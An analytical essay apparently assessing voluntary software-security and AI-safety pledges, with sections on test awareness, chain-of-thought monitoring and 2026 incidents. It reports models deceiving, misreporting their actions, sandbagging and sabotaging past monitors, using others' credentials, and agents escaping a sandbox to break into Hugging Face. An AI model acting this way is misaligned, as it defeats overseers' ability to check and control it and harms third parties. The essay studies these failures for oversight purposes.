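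The figure of about 10% for the software pledge is the share of launch signatories that published reports, while the 53% average for the White House commitments is a share of indicators. Wang and colleagues found that eight of the 16 White House signatories, or 50%, had published material about how they were keeping their promises. This is also a share of companies, so it is closer to the software figure, but the two still aren't quite comparable because the software figure comes from an incomplete list.

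If someone scored the imaginary payroll company on the software pledge with one yes-or-no question for each goal, its minimal first year of work might earn seven out of seven. On a scale like SaferAI's, the same work might earn 10% or 25% on most goals. Neither score would show whether the payroll service still had an SQL injection flaw.

### What graders could do for the software pledge

Outside reviewers are useful partly because companies grade themselves generously. Meta said it had met its promise to share information with other companies and governments because it had published material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave credit under that promise only for information that went beyond public disclosures. Salesforce said it used its bounty programme to find weaknesses, but the reviewers gave the company no point because it hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems.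 An outside reviewer of the software pledge could have asked Fortinet and AWS for the dates and totals missing from their claims.

One reason nobody has done this is probably the number of software signatories, and many are small companies that few journalists or academics follow. But a reviewer could start with the 68 that signed at the launch. Scoring each on the seven goals would take 476 decisions, four fewer than Wang and colleagues made for the 16 AI companies.

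Some of those decisions, such as the ones on disclosure policies and CVE records, would also be easier than the ones reviewers of AI companies face. Those reviewers have to decide whether a safety team has enough authority, or whether a partnership with a charity counts as protecting children.

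## Whether the promises changed what companies did

Scoring all 68 launch signatories would show which of them kept the pledge, but not whether the pledge changed what they did. Suppose a company decided in January 2024 to turn on MFA by default that autumn. It signed the pledge in May and turned on MFA in October, as planned. The company kept its promise and its customers are safer, but the pledge made no difference, because the company would have turned on MFA without it.

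The pledge makes such cases likely, because a company that already meets a goal has only to describe how.

### What was under way before the software pledge

Several signatories were already doing much of what they pledged when they signed. Fortinet had a disclosure policy and put CWE codes in its CVE records, and Sophos required MFA for all users. Chris Betz, the security chief of AWS, told The Record that the company was already "well aligned" with the pledge when it signed. Statements like his need some caution, since a company that sells cloud services has a reason to say it was already secure, but if he was right, AWS had little left to change.

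Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, a few months after the Chinese break-in to federal officials' Outlook accounts. According to The Record, it also promised in 2023 to halve the time it took to fix flaws in its cloud services, and it began publishing CWE codes for its other products in January 2024. All of this came before the pledge, so the pledge cannot explain the initiative. Easterly nevertheless lists it among the things Secure by Design "has accomplished so far". The wider programme may have had some influence, because CISA published its white paper seven months before Microsoft acted, but the break-in explains the initiative at least as well.

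CISA also links to Snowflake's ban on password-only logins as an example of progress on the pledge. In spring 2024, attackers had used stolen passwords to copy data from Snowflake customers whose accounts lacked MFA. Those attacks gave Snowflake a strong reason to ban such logins whether or not it had signed the pledge.

Other changes came after the signing. In mid-October 2024, Microsoft began requiring MFA for customers who sign in to Azure and two of its other cloud services, and Fortinet introduced a similar rule for its own cloud services. The pledge is more likely to have caused these changes, but their timing shows only that it could have. To tell whether it did, a reader would need to know what each company had planned in April 2024.

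### Safety frameworks before and after Seoul

The same problem arises with the AI promises. Anthropic published its first frontier safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit of May 2024. The summit may have influenced later versions of these frameworks, but only the other nine signatories that have a framework could have written their first one because of it.

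The timing of the frameworks suggests that the promises had an effect. Several of the nine companies, including Meta and Microsoft, published their first framework in the days before the Paris summit, the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. Large companies working independently probably would not have finished the same unusual kind of document in the same fortnight.

The deadline explains when companies published their frameworks better than why they wrote them. The European Union was drafting its code of practice at the time, so companies that sell AI in Europe might have needed a similar document within a year anyway. For them, the Seoul commitments may have moved publication forward by only a few months. A company could also have written down what it was already doing, in which case the commitments made its practices easier to inspect but did not make its models safer.

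There is little hope of a better test, because so many of the leading developers signed that few similar companies remain for comparison.

The effect of the White House commitments is even harder to assess. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, at the end of 2024, so nobody knows what the scores would have been before July 2023. The early signatories' higher scores could mean that the commitments worked, or that the most careful companies signed first. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify whether it changed what they did. Such a report would be more convincing if the company also published its plans from before it signed.

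### The case that the pledge sped up the work

Cable made a fairly modest claim for the software pledge, telling The Record that it was helping companies make incremental improvements "at a greater speed than they've been able to do before". That could be true even if the companies had already planned most of the work.

Getting a company to act sooner can be valuable but hard to detect. Suppose a company had planned to turn on MFA by default in 2026, but the pledge prompted it to do so in 2024. Its customers would gain two years of protection. A reviewer comparing the company with its original plan would see a large effect in 2025 but none in 2027.

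The pledge might have sped up the work through CISA's technical exchanges, monthly meetings where signatories presented what they were doing. Cable said companies had found them valuable. An engineer who hears how another company solved a problem may avoid months of trial and error. Cable's example was the growing practice of issuing CVEs for flaws in cloud services, which the pledge does not generally require. The meetings may have helped spread this practice, but they can't explain why Microsoft adopted it, because Microsoft started in late June 2024 and CISA held the first exchange in July.

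Cable helped to run the programme, so he was not a neutral judge of it. He also gave no figure for how fast companies had worked before.

Okta offers more specific evidence. David Bradbury, its security chief, told The Record that "in the process of making this commitment" the company had found exceptions to some of its default settings, which it intended to remove. The pledge worked as a checklist for Okta, which already had a high rate of MFA among administrators and might not have looked for the remaining gaps that year if it hadn't signed. Bradbury was describing his own company's conduct and didn't say how many gaps there were, but he did identify something Okta found because it signed, which most progress reports don't do.

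### How much can change without a pledge

Security practices can improve quickly at companies that have signed no pledge. In *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025) searched the websites of the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index, the DAX, for a way to report security flaws. The share of companies that offered one rose from 50% in spring 2023 to 92.5% in January 2025.

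None of the 40 companies appears by name on CISA's list of 267 signatories. One of the 40, Deutsche Telekom, has a brand on the list, T-Mobile, but one company can't account for a rise of 17. If all 40 had signed a CISA pledge in the summer of 2023, CISA could have announced in January 2025 that the pledge had nearly doubled the share of companies with a reporting channel.

The rise is smaller on a measure closer to CISA's goal. Neef and colleagues counted a company if it had either a disclosure programme or a file called security.txt, which tells researchers whom to contact. A company can add such a file in an afternoon without promising anything about lawsuits. The share with an actual disclosure programme still rose by 25 percentage points in under two years, from 47.5% to 72.5%.

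Neef and colleagues can't say what caused the change. Only eight companies answered their questions, and two of those mentioned legal compliance. One said its main aim was to comply with two European laws, the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act. The researchers may also have caused some of the change. They wrote to the companies in 2023 to ask about their disclosure programmes, and some companies may have noticed for the first time that they didn't have one.

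The German figures are therefore a reason for caution, but they can't be used to estimate what American software makers would have done without the pledge. Most of the 40 companies sell products such as cars, chemicals and insurance, and they were preparing for European rules that affect some American companies less. CISA also launched its pledge between the two counts, so it may have slightly influenced the German companies too.

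### The comparison that would answer the question

To separate the pledge's effect from a background trend, a researcher would compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, before and after the launch. Suppose signatories included an accurate CWE code in 60% of their CVE records in the year before the pledge and 90% in the year after, while the share at similar companies that never signed rose from 55% to 75%. The signatories improved by 30 percentage points and the others by 20, so the best estimate of the pledge's added effect is 10 points.

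This calculation assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the pledge. Nobody can observe that, but a researcher can check whether the groups were improving at the same rate in earlier years. If signatories were already gaining five points a year more than the others, that trend might explain half of the apparent effect, or all of it over a longer period.

No such comparison seems to exist for the Secure by Design pledge, although much of the data is public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies a different voluntary programme, Project Glasswing, in which some software makers gained access to a frontier AI model. The paper uses CVE records and two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one kept by CISA and one by the security company VulnCheck. Researchers could use these catalogues to test whether attackers exploited fewer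 flaws in pledge signatories' products, which is much closer to what customers care about than a count of blog posts.

Some companies in one of the Glasswing study's comparison groups may have gained access when the programme expanded on 2 June 2026, so the study ends those comparisons in May. Researchers studying the pledge would face the same difficulty, because roughly 200 companies signed after the launch. They could still use a company that signed in November 2024 as a comparison for the launch signatories until the day it signed.

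Some markets have few non-signatories suitable for comparison with signatories. Fortinet's obvious rivals include Check Point, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, and all four are on CISA's list of signatories.

Comparing signers with non-signers could also miss part of the pledge's effect. Easterly expected each signature to raise standards across the industry. If she was right, some non-signers improved because their competitors did, and subtracting their improvement from the signers' would understate the pledge's effect.

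### Who signs

Because companies choose whether to sign, those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their security, a problem researchers call selection.

Companies with good security may sign first because the pledge requires little extra work from them. AWS may be an example. Resilient Cyber points out that many signatories are security companies, such as Huntress and Qualys, which also gain customers when other software makers take security more seriously. These companies might look better than ordinary makers of payroll or scheduling software even if the pledge had no effect.

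Companies with weak practices may also sign, because they most need a good reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how a voluntary programme can become a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies would respond to public pressure differently, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once they have all adopted the same code, the careless companies look like the careful ones. After an accident, a member can also point to the code as evidence that it wasn't negligent.

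This kind of selection can mislead in either direction. Weak companies have more easy improvements left to make, so they may improve quickly after signing and make the pledge look effective. But if they signed to escape pressure, they may do less once the pressure eases. A careless company can also benefit from other companies' good reputation. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which leaves each company with less reason to do its part.

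### What happened in the chemical industry

King and Lenox tested these ideas on Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical industry association began in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

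The codes resembled CISA's pledge in important ways. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but by no set amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

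Chemical plants had a long public record of outcomes, which software companies still lack. From 1987, American plants above a certain size had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the government, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. King and Lenox based their comparison on reports from 3,606 plants, covering 1987 to 1996.

1. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
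2. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit.
3. They compared each plant's actual emissions with that estimate. If a paint factory of its size would normally emit 1,000 units and it emitted 1,300, it was dirtier than its peers.
4. They combined the plants owned by each company and tested whether members improved faster than non-members.

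Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990, members reduced their emissions relative to their peers more slowly than non-members did.

When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in that last result was no longer statistically significant. However, that test is limited because it relies on the few companies that joined or left the programme during the period. They therefore conclude that there is no sign the programme helped, and they are less sure that it did harm. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more thoroughly.

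Over the same decade, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The association behind Responsible Care, now called the American Chemistry Council, could easily have taken credit for its members' share of that fall. It still publishes figures of this kind. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 39% reduction in the intensity of members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017. The figure covers only members, so it doesn't show whether other companies made similar cuts.

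The results also allow a more favourable reading. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. This would be a strange version of Easterly's ripple effect, since it would not have reached the companies that made the promise.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later working paper, dealt with selection more directly, using the characteristics of a company's other plants to help separate the effect of membership from differences in the kinds of companies that join. It found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution intensity relative to equivalent plants. In the published version, which covered more plants, the researchers estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

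The same programme seems to have done better on accidents. Economists who studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Because companies that joined may have differed from those that didn't, the economists used pressure from pollution regulators, which pushed companies to join but, they assumed, had no effect of its own on accidents. If that pressure also made managers more careful about explosions, the estimate is too high. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a much smaller fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

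Even the smaller figure is a real benefit, and it counts against the view that promises without penalties never work. The difference may exist because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies are more likely to act on an industry programme's advice when they themselves gain from it. Software flaws are more like pollution in this respect, because most of the losses from insecure software fall on customers.

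In 2005, Responsible Care began requiring members to obtain third-party certification, an outside check it had previously lacked. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' plants with others before and after the change. Emissions were falling in both groups, but certification did not make them fall faster at members' plants than elsewhere. A similar comparison of accidents at 1,460 plants also found no significant effect.

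These results are slightly at odds with King's own advice. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, he writes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. But he also says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and give members a forum to discuss problems and agree new rules. Certifying that a plant has the right procedures may not change much if a plant that follows them can still pollute without consequences. CISA's technical exchanges gave software makers a forum, but not outside checks or the threat of regulation.

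## Whether the promises reach defects nobody can see

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because chemical plants can measure their emissions. Software makers and AI developers have no such measure because they can't count flaws that nobody has found. Whether a pledge can address those flaws depends on what it takes to notice them.

### Three kinds of defect

Any buyer can see some defects. A hospital, for example, can check whether a new device accepts the default password printed in every copy of the manual. Other defects take a competent tester to find. By typing pieces of database commands into the surname field of a payroll service, she may find an SQL injection flaw, and once she has used it to copy everyone's salary, nobody will dispute that it is a flaw.

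The hardest defects are those that even the maker may not recognise. Suppose a developer asks a model to redesign the software that monitors its other models. The model writes 40,000 lines of code that pass every test, and plausibly explains each design choice. One choice makes some kinds of activity slightly less likely to reach the monitors. An engineer who reads that part of the code may think the choice is a reasonable way to save computing time, and she may be right. To call it misalignment, she would have to know why the model chose it, or understand the whole design better than the model does.

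| Who can notice the defect | Software example | What the pledge asks for | AI example | What the AI promises ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer | Default passwords | Progress towards removing them | A new model with no report on its limits | A public report |
| A competent tester | SQL injection, memory-safety errors | Work on at least one vulnerability class; permission for outsiders to test | A model that explains how to make a nerve agent if the user rephrases the request | Red-teaming, capability tests, bounties, outside audits |
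| Perhaps nobody, including the maker | A planted flaw that looks like an honest mistake | Nothing specific | Misalignment in work too complex for evaluators to judge | Controls that monitor alignment, by no particular method |

A competent tester can find a defect like the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, even though competent people missed it for decades. It was hard to find but easy to recognise, because a tester can prove that such a flaw exists by exploiting it. Most dangerous software flaws are like this. But a tester looking for misalignment may have evidence of it and still not know what the evidence means.

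### Methods that rule out a whole class

Testing finds flaws one at a time, and testers never know whether they have found the last one. The software pledge's best remedy is to build products so that a whole class of vulnerability can't occur, which removes the need to find each flaw. CISA says most of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit belong to classes that manufacturers can often prevent this way.

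Parametrised queries, which keep a user's text separate from the database command, can prevent defects that nobody has found if a company uses them everywhere. Suppose a payroll service contains 3,000 database queries. Testers could attack them one by one and still miss a query that runs only on the last day of the tax year. The company could instead give its programmers one approved database function that accepts only commands fixed in advance, and automatically reject any code that bypasses it. Its security team would then have to check one function and one rule instead of 3,000 queries.

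CISA recommends "building blocks" that make a type of mistake impossible or much harder to introduce. January 2025 guidance on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime reporting centre, also advises software makers to build products in a way that "systematically prevents" SQL injection.

A parametrised query can take a surname or a date as a parameter, but usually not a column name, so a page that lets users choose which column to sort by needs separate protection, such as a fixed list of permitted columns. Parametrised queries also won't stop the service from showing one employee another's salary if a programmer forgot to check who was asking.

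Memory-safe languages do the same for memory errors. If a Rust program has reserved space for a 64-character name and receives 80 characters, a check stops it before the extra characters overwrite anything. Before a program can run, Rust's compiler also rejects code that might keep using memory after giving it up. Programmers can still make these mistakes, but they usually cause an error message or a crash rather than give an attacker a way in.

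The best evidence that this works comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of 70%. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't shrink only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

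Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code, which is about five million lines long, or 0.2 per million lines. The figure for its C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million.

A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and Vander Stoep claims only a "more than 1000x" reduction. The Rust code is also generally newer, so people have had less time to search it for flaws. But even if it contained ten more, the rate would be 2.2 per million lines, about 450 times lower than in C and C++.

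The one flaw Google found was in code that Rust's protection doesn't fully cover. Programmers who write an operating system sometimes need to do things the compiler can't check, and Rust lets them mark that code as "unsafe". About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. The flaw, an error in unsafe code, would have let an image-handling component write past the end of its memory, but Google fixed it before any public release. As a second defence, Android surrounds some pieces of memory with areas that a program can't touch, so the error would have caused a crash instead of giving an attacker control.

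Cost is the usual objection to changing languages, since a large company may have many millions of lines of older code. Google mostly left its old code alone and concentrated on new code. It found that changes written in Rust needed about 20% fewer revisions than similar changes in C++ and spent about 25% less time in review. It had to undo medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These results make it hard to argue that a large software maker can't afford to start, but Google was measuring its own engineers, and a company of ten people new to Rust would probably have a harder first year.

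Android's improvement can't be credited to the pledge, because Google's figures were improving years before it signed and the pledge excludes consumer products such as phone operating systems. Android still shows what a signatory could achieve if it took the vulnerability-class goal seriously, though the goal is worded too loosely to require that much.

### Whether any AI promise offers a similar guarantee

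None of the three AI texts names a development method that rules out a class of misbehaviour. They mostly commit developers to looking for danger through red-teaming, risk assessments and audits. The Seoul promise to abandon a model that no safeguard can make acceptable would prevent that model from causing harm, but it takes effect only if the company's tests have found the danger.

The difference is largely technical. Engineers can define a memory error exactly, so a compiler can check for it. Nobody can yet define "doing what the developer intended" precisely enough for a computer to check for it in a model's billions of numbers. Developers instead reward behaviour that people or programs grade highly. A model trained this way may learn to produce work that only looks good, and the graders can't always distinguish it from good work.

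OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes what a stronger assurance might look like. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that rewards a model for its results. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

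The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of OpenAI's proposed guidelines. Developers would clean up training tasks so that a model doesn't earn rewards for cheating, and would penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Like the software approach, this tries to prevent a kind of misbehaviour at its source, but reviewers can only remove the opportunities for cheating that they recognise.

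Containment is a better candidate for a promise. A model with no connection to outside networks can't break into another company's computers, whatever its aims. A developer could promise that no model in training would have such a connection, and an auditor could check this without judging the model's aims.

Such a promise would conflict with developers' desire for models to learn to use the web. It would also stop applying at release, when customers connect the model to their own systems. And it would depend on careful engineering. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in one case an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. Still, engineers know how to look for such gaps and close them, but they don't know how to do the same for misalignment.

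The companies' own frameworks don't fill the gap. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. They tend to cover a fixed list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, without a process for detecting others. A developer could run every test in such a framework and never notice that its model had become very good at manipulating the company's own staff. One remedy is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a list of things to look for. Testers may still miss an unknown danger, but a company can promise to do this work and report how much time it spent.

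The frameworks are also weak on loss of control, the risk that a model acts outside its developer's control. Most describe research the company might pursue rather than safeguards it will apply. That may accurately reflect the state of the science, but it leaves outsiders without specific safeguards to check.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

A company that can't rule out a class of flaws can still estimate how many its testers missed by having two teams search the same product separately and comparing what they find. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

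Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, and 20 flaws appear on both lists.

1. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40 flaws, or half.
2. If it found half of all the flaws in the product, its 30 are half of the total. The total is therefore about 60, which is 40 × 30 / 20.
3. Together, the teams found 50 different flaws, because 40 + 30 counts the 20 shared ones twice.
4. About 10 flaws therefore remain unseen.

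This number would be useful to a customer, and getting it would cost little more than hiring a second team and comparing the lists. But calculating it requires assuming that one team's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other team found it.

Suppose the program also has 100 flaws that appear only after it has run for a month, and neither team ran it for longer than a day. The teams would find the same 40 and 30 flaws, with the same 20 in common, and would again estimate that 10 remained, when the actual number was 110. They couldn't detect the error from their results, because the estimate can't include a kind of flaw that both teams were bound to miss.

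A milder version of this problem is probably common. If some flaws are easy to find, both teams will find them, so their lists will overlap a lot and the estimate will be too low. Dividing the work makes the estimate too high. If one team concentrates on the login page and the other on payments, they may have only five flaws in common. The formula then gives a total of 240, even if the two teams have found nearly everything.

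A third search by a different method can improve the estimate. Suppose the company next uses an AI tool that finds 40 flaws, only 20 of which are among the 50 already known. The same calculation gives 50 × 40 / 20, or about 100 flaws in total, so the earlier estimate of 60 was too low. The AI tool may also miss some kinds of flaws, and the new estimate would still leave out any kinds that the human teams miss too.

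This method would be hard to apply to an AI model's misalignment. Two software testers can usually agree whether they have found the same faulty line of code. But if one evaluator catches a model lying about a failed test and another catches it hiding a deleted file, they may have found two flaws or two signs of one. Without an agreed way to count flaws, nobody can measure the overlap between the evaluators' findings.

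Evaluators of the same model may also share blind spots because of the access they receive. The four organisations that now assess OpenAI's models from inside the company have different tasks. According to ITPro, Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. Goodfire studies models during training, METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

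This variety should help them notice different problems. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. If a warning exists only in a conversation between two engineers, all four could miss it for the same reason.

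### Why more reported flaws can be good news

The number of flaws a company reports depends on how many its product contains and how hard anyone looked for them. Suppose a product contains 60 flaws. In the first year the company finds, fixes and reports 20, which leaves 40. In the second year it hires better testers, who find 30 of those, and it fixes and reports them too, which leaves 10. The number of flaws reported per year has risen by half, even though the product has become much safer.

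CISA warns against treating the mere presence of CVEs as a bad sign, because if customers punished companies for high counts, the easiest response would be to stop looking for vulnerabilities.

Counts of AI incidents need the same care. OpenAI has been reviewing what its newer models did during testing and says it could find more incidents (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A developer that didn't review its records would have fewer incidents to announce, so ranking developers by the number they disclose alone would reward those that review the least.

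### Models that notice they are being tested

Unlike ordinary software, a model can change its behaviour when someone inspects it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and that they were less likely to misbehave in secret in those cases.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often think about what a test is for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company had expected them to behave better in tests. The difference may depend on what a model thinks the test is about. For example, a model that takes a warning for part of a puzzle might try to get past it.

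The two findings concern different kinds of behaviour, so they don't contradict each other, but together they make test results harder to interpret. A developer could treat its results as optimistic if models always behaved better when tested, but if the error can go either way, the developer doesn't know which way to correct. In OpenAI's study, models that scored better in the test also tended to behave better in real use, so the test could still help a developer choose between two models, even if it couldn't show how often either would misbehave.

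Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by having a new model continue a real conversation with an earlier model. But if the task involves tools, such as file search, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and an inconsistency may reveal that it is a test. OpenAI notes that one generation of models may easily recognize a test that seemed real to the previous one.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for two later models, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as finding more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored about the same on most alignment tests. He argues that this means OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. His argument is plausible, but the scores can't prove it.

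OpenAI has proposed in its September guidelines that developers track how often models recognise tests and set a level at which training must stop. This is one of the more useful ideas in the guidelines because it helps check whether test results are reliable. A future pledge could commit developers to a specific numerical limit. This measure would still miss a model that recognises a test without showing it.

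### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers use other programs to scan it for signs of trouble. A model about to delete a colleague's files may first write that it plans to do so. The chain of thought gives evaluators some evidence of a model's aims that they can't get from its finished work alone.

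That evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

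The same document reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal company tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Both claims may be true, but the finding about monitoring makes the flags harder to interpret. If each model did 100 seriously wrong things, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags despite behaving just as badly.

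OpenAI has no evidence that this happened. Its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. Astra did better than Sol in other alignment tests, and the company found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. A developer could make the comparison more convincing by planting known misbehaviour among the tasks and publishing the share its monitors catch for each model. If the monitors caught 80% of the planted cases for both models, a fall in flags would suggest that misbehaviour had fallen.

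Trying to fix the problem during training can make it worse. If a grading program lowers a model's reward for bad plans in its chain of thought, the model may stop making such plans, or it may merely stop writing them down. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning entirely from automated graders. Thezvi writes that the company doesn't seem to have a plan to fix the problem. He points out that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading these monitors in some tests.

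### A model OpenAI held back and an attack it failed to prevent

Two events in 2026 show what alignment testing could and couldn't do at OpenAI. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

OpenAI's tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking with the user first. According to Digital Trends, it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

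OpenAI gave up a planned product because of what its tests found. This is good evidence that tests can find some kinds of misalignment before release, and it shows that at least one developer has acted on bad results. A reader of the Seoul commitments would hope for such a decision, although the reported problem was a failure to meet OpenAI's own alignment bar, not a dangerous ability.

But these defects left evidence that people could check. If a model reports that it changed two files and the computer's records list five, a tester can spot the mismatch without understanding the model's motives. The records would also show whether it used a service that the user told it not to use. The same method wouldn't help the engineer with 40,000 lines of redesigned monitoring software. The record of what the model did would be complete and accurate, but she would still have to judge whether it had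 done the job honestly.

Fixing the defect may also be harder than finding it. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. An agent that treats access restrictions as obstacles to get around will finish more tasks, so fixing this defect may make it less useful. Programmers can usually remove a memory error without that tradeoff.

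The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is evidence on the other side. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment, reached outside systems and broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete their assignment. The test was meant to measure what the agents could do, and its designers had relied on the environment to contain them. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It restarted its large frontier training run on 28 August under new requirements.

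The incident shows that a developer can cause harm by following the usual practice of testing for dangerous abilities. Software testing carries some risk too, but a test for SQL injection doesn't normally move on to someone else's database by itself. The incident doesn't show that alignment tests are useless, since a test of hacking ability may reveal little about whether a model respects limits.

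OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a layered approach that combines model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. Google's image-handling flaw supports this approach, because the second defence would have worked even though the first had failed. The layers help less if one cause can defeat several of them. A model that recognises tests might pass the alignment checks, and if it can also control what it writes in its reasoning, it might evade the monitors as well. A sandbox doesn't depend on the model's honesty in this way, which is a good reason to prioritise securing it.

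The two events can't be compared as one success and one failure. Outsiders learn about a defect when a developer finds and announces it, or when it harms someone who complains. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed its tests by hiding its faults, OpenAI would have released it, and nobody would yet count it as a failure.

### What AI tools change about old software flaws

AI tools are making many more software flaws findable. When companies signed CISA's pledge in 2024, a flaw that experts had missed for decades was effectively invisible. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD that experts had missed for 27 years. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

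This makes it harder for a software maker to argue that no reasonable search would have found its old memory errors. It also makes the vulnerability-class goal more urgent, because attackers can use similar tools. A company that finds 500 old flaws with an AI tool has to write 500 patches and persuade its customers to install them before someone else finds the same flaws, while a company whose code can't contain that class of flaw avoids that work. Signatories may also report far more CVEs for a few years, which would make a simple before-and-after count even less useful for judging the pledge.

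AI tools can search for misalignment too. OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to find situations where another model misbehaves. The agents change a task, watch how the model responds and try again. They have caught models using other people's passwords or keys to finish a job, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user.

Anyone can check these discoveries once the auditor has pointed them out, as with old software flaws. A person who could never have found the OpenBSD flaw can still run the attack and watch the machine crash. But if an auditor agent reports a subtly dishonest design in 40,000 lines of code written by another model, an engineer has opinions from two AI systems and may be unable to judge either. If the developer trained both systems in similar ways, the auditor may approve the design for the same reason the other model chose it.

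## What happens when a company misses or rewrites its promise

Sophos told its customers when it fell short of its plans, but a signatory that publishes nothing faces no penalty from CISA. The agency says on its progress page that it does "not enforce nor verify" adherence to the pledge. Cable told The Record that CISA "won't necessarily be taking companies off the pledge", because it wanted customers and the public to see whether companies had followed through.

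It makes some sense to keep a company on the pledge's list of signers even if it doesn't follow through. Suppose a company signs in May 2024 and publishes nothing, and CISA removes its name a year later. A hospital that reads the list in July 2025 can't tell that the company ever signed. If the name stays, the hospital can see that the company made a promise and ask what came of it.

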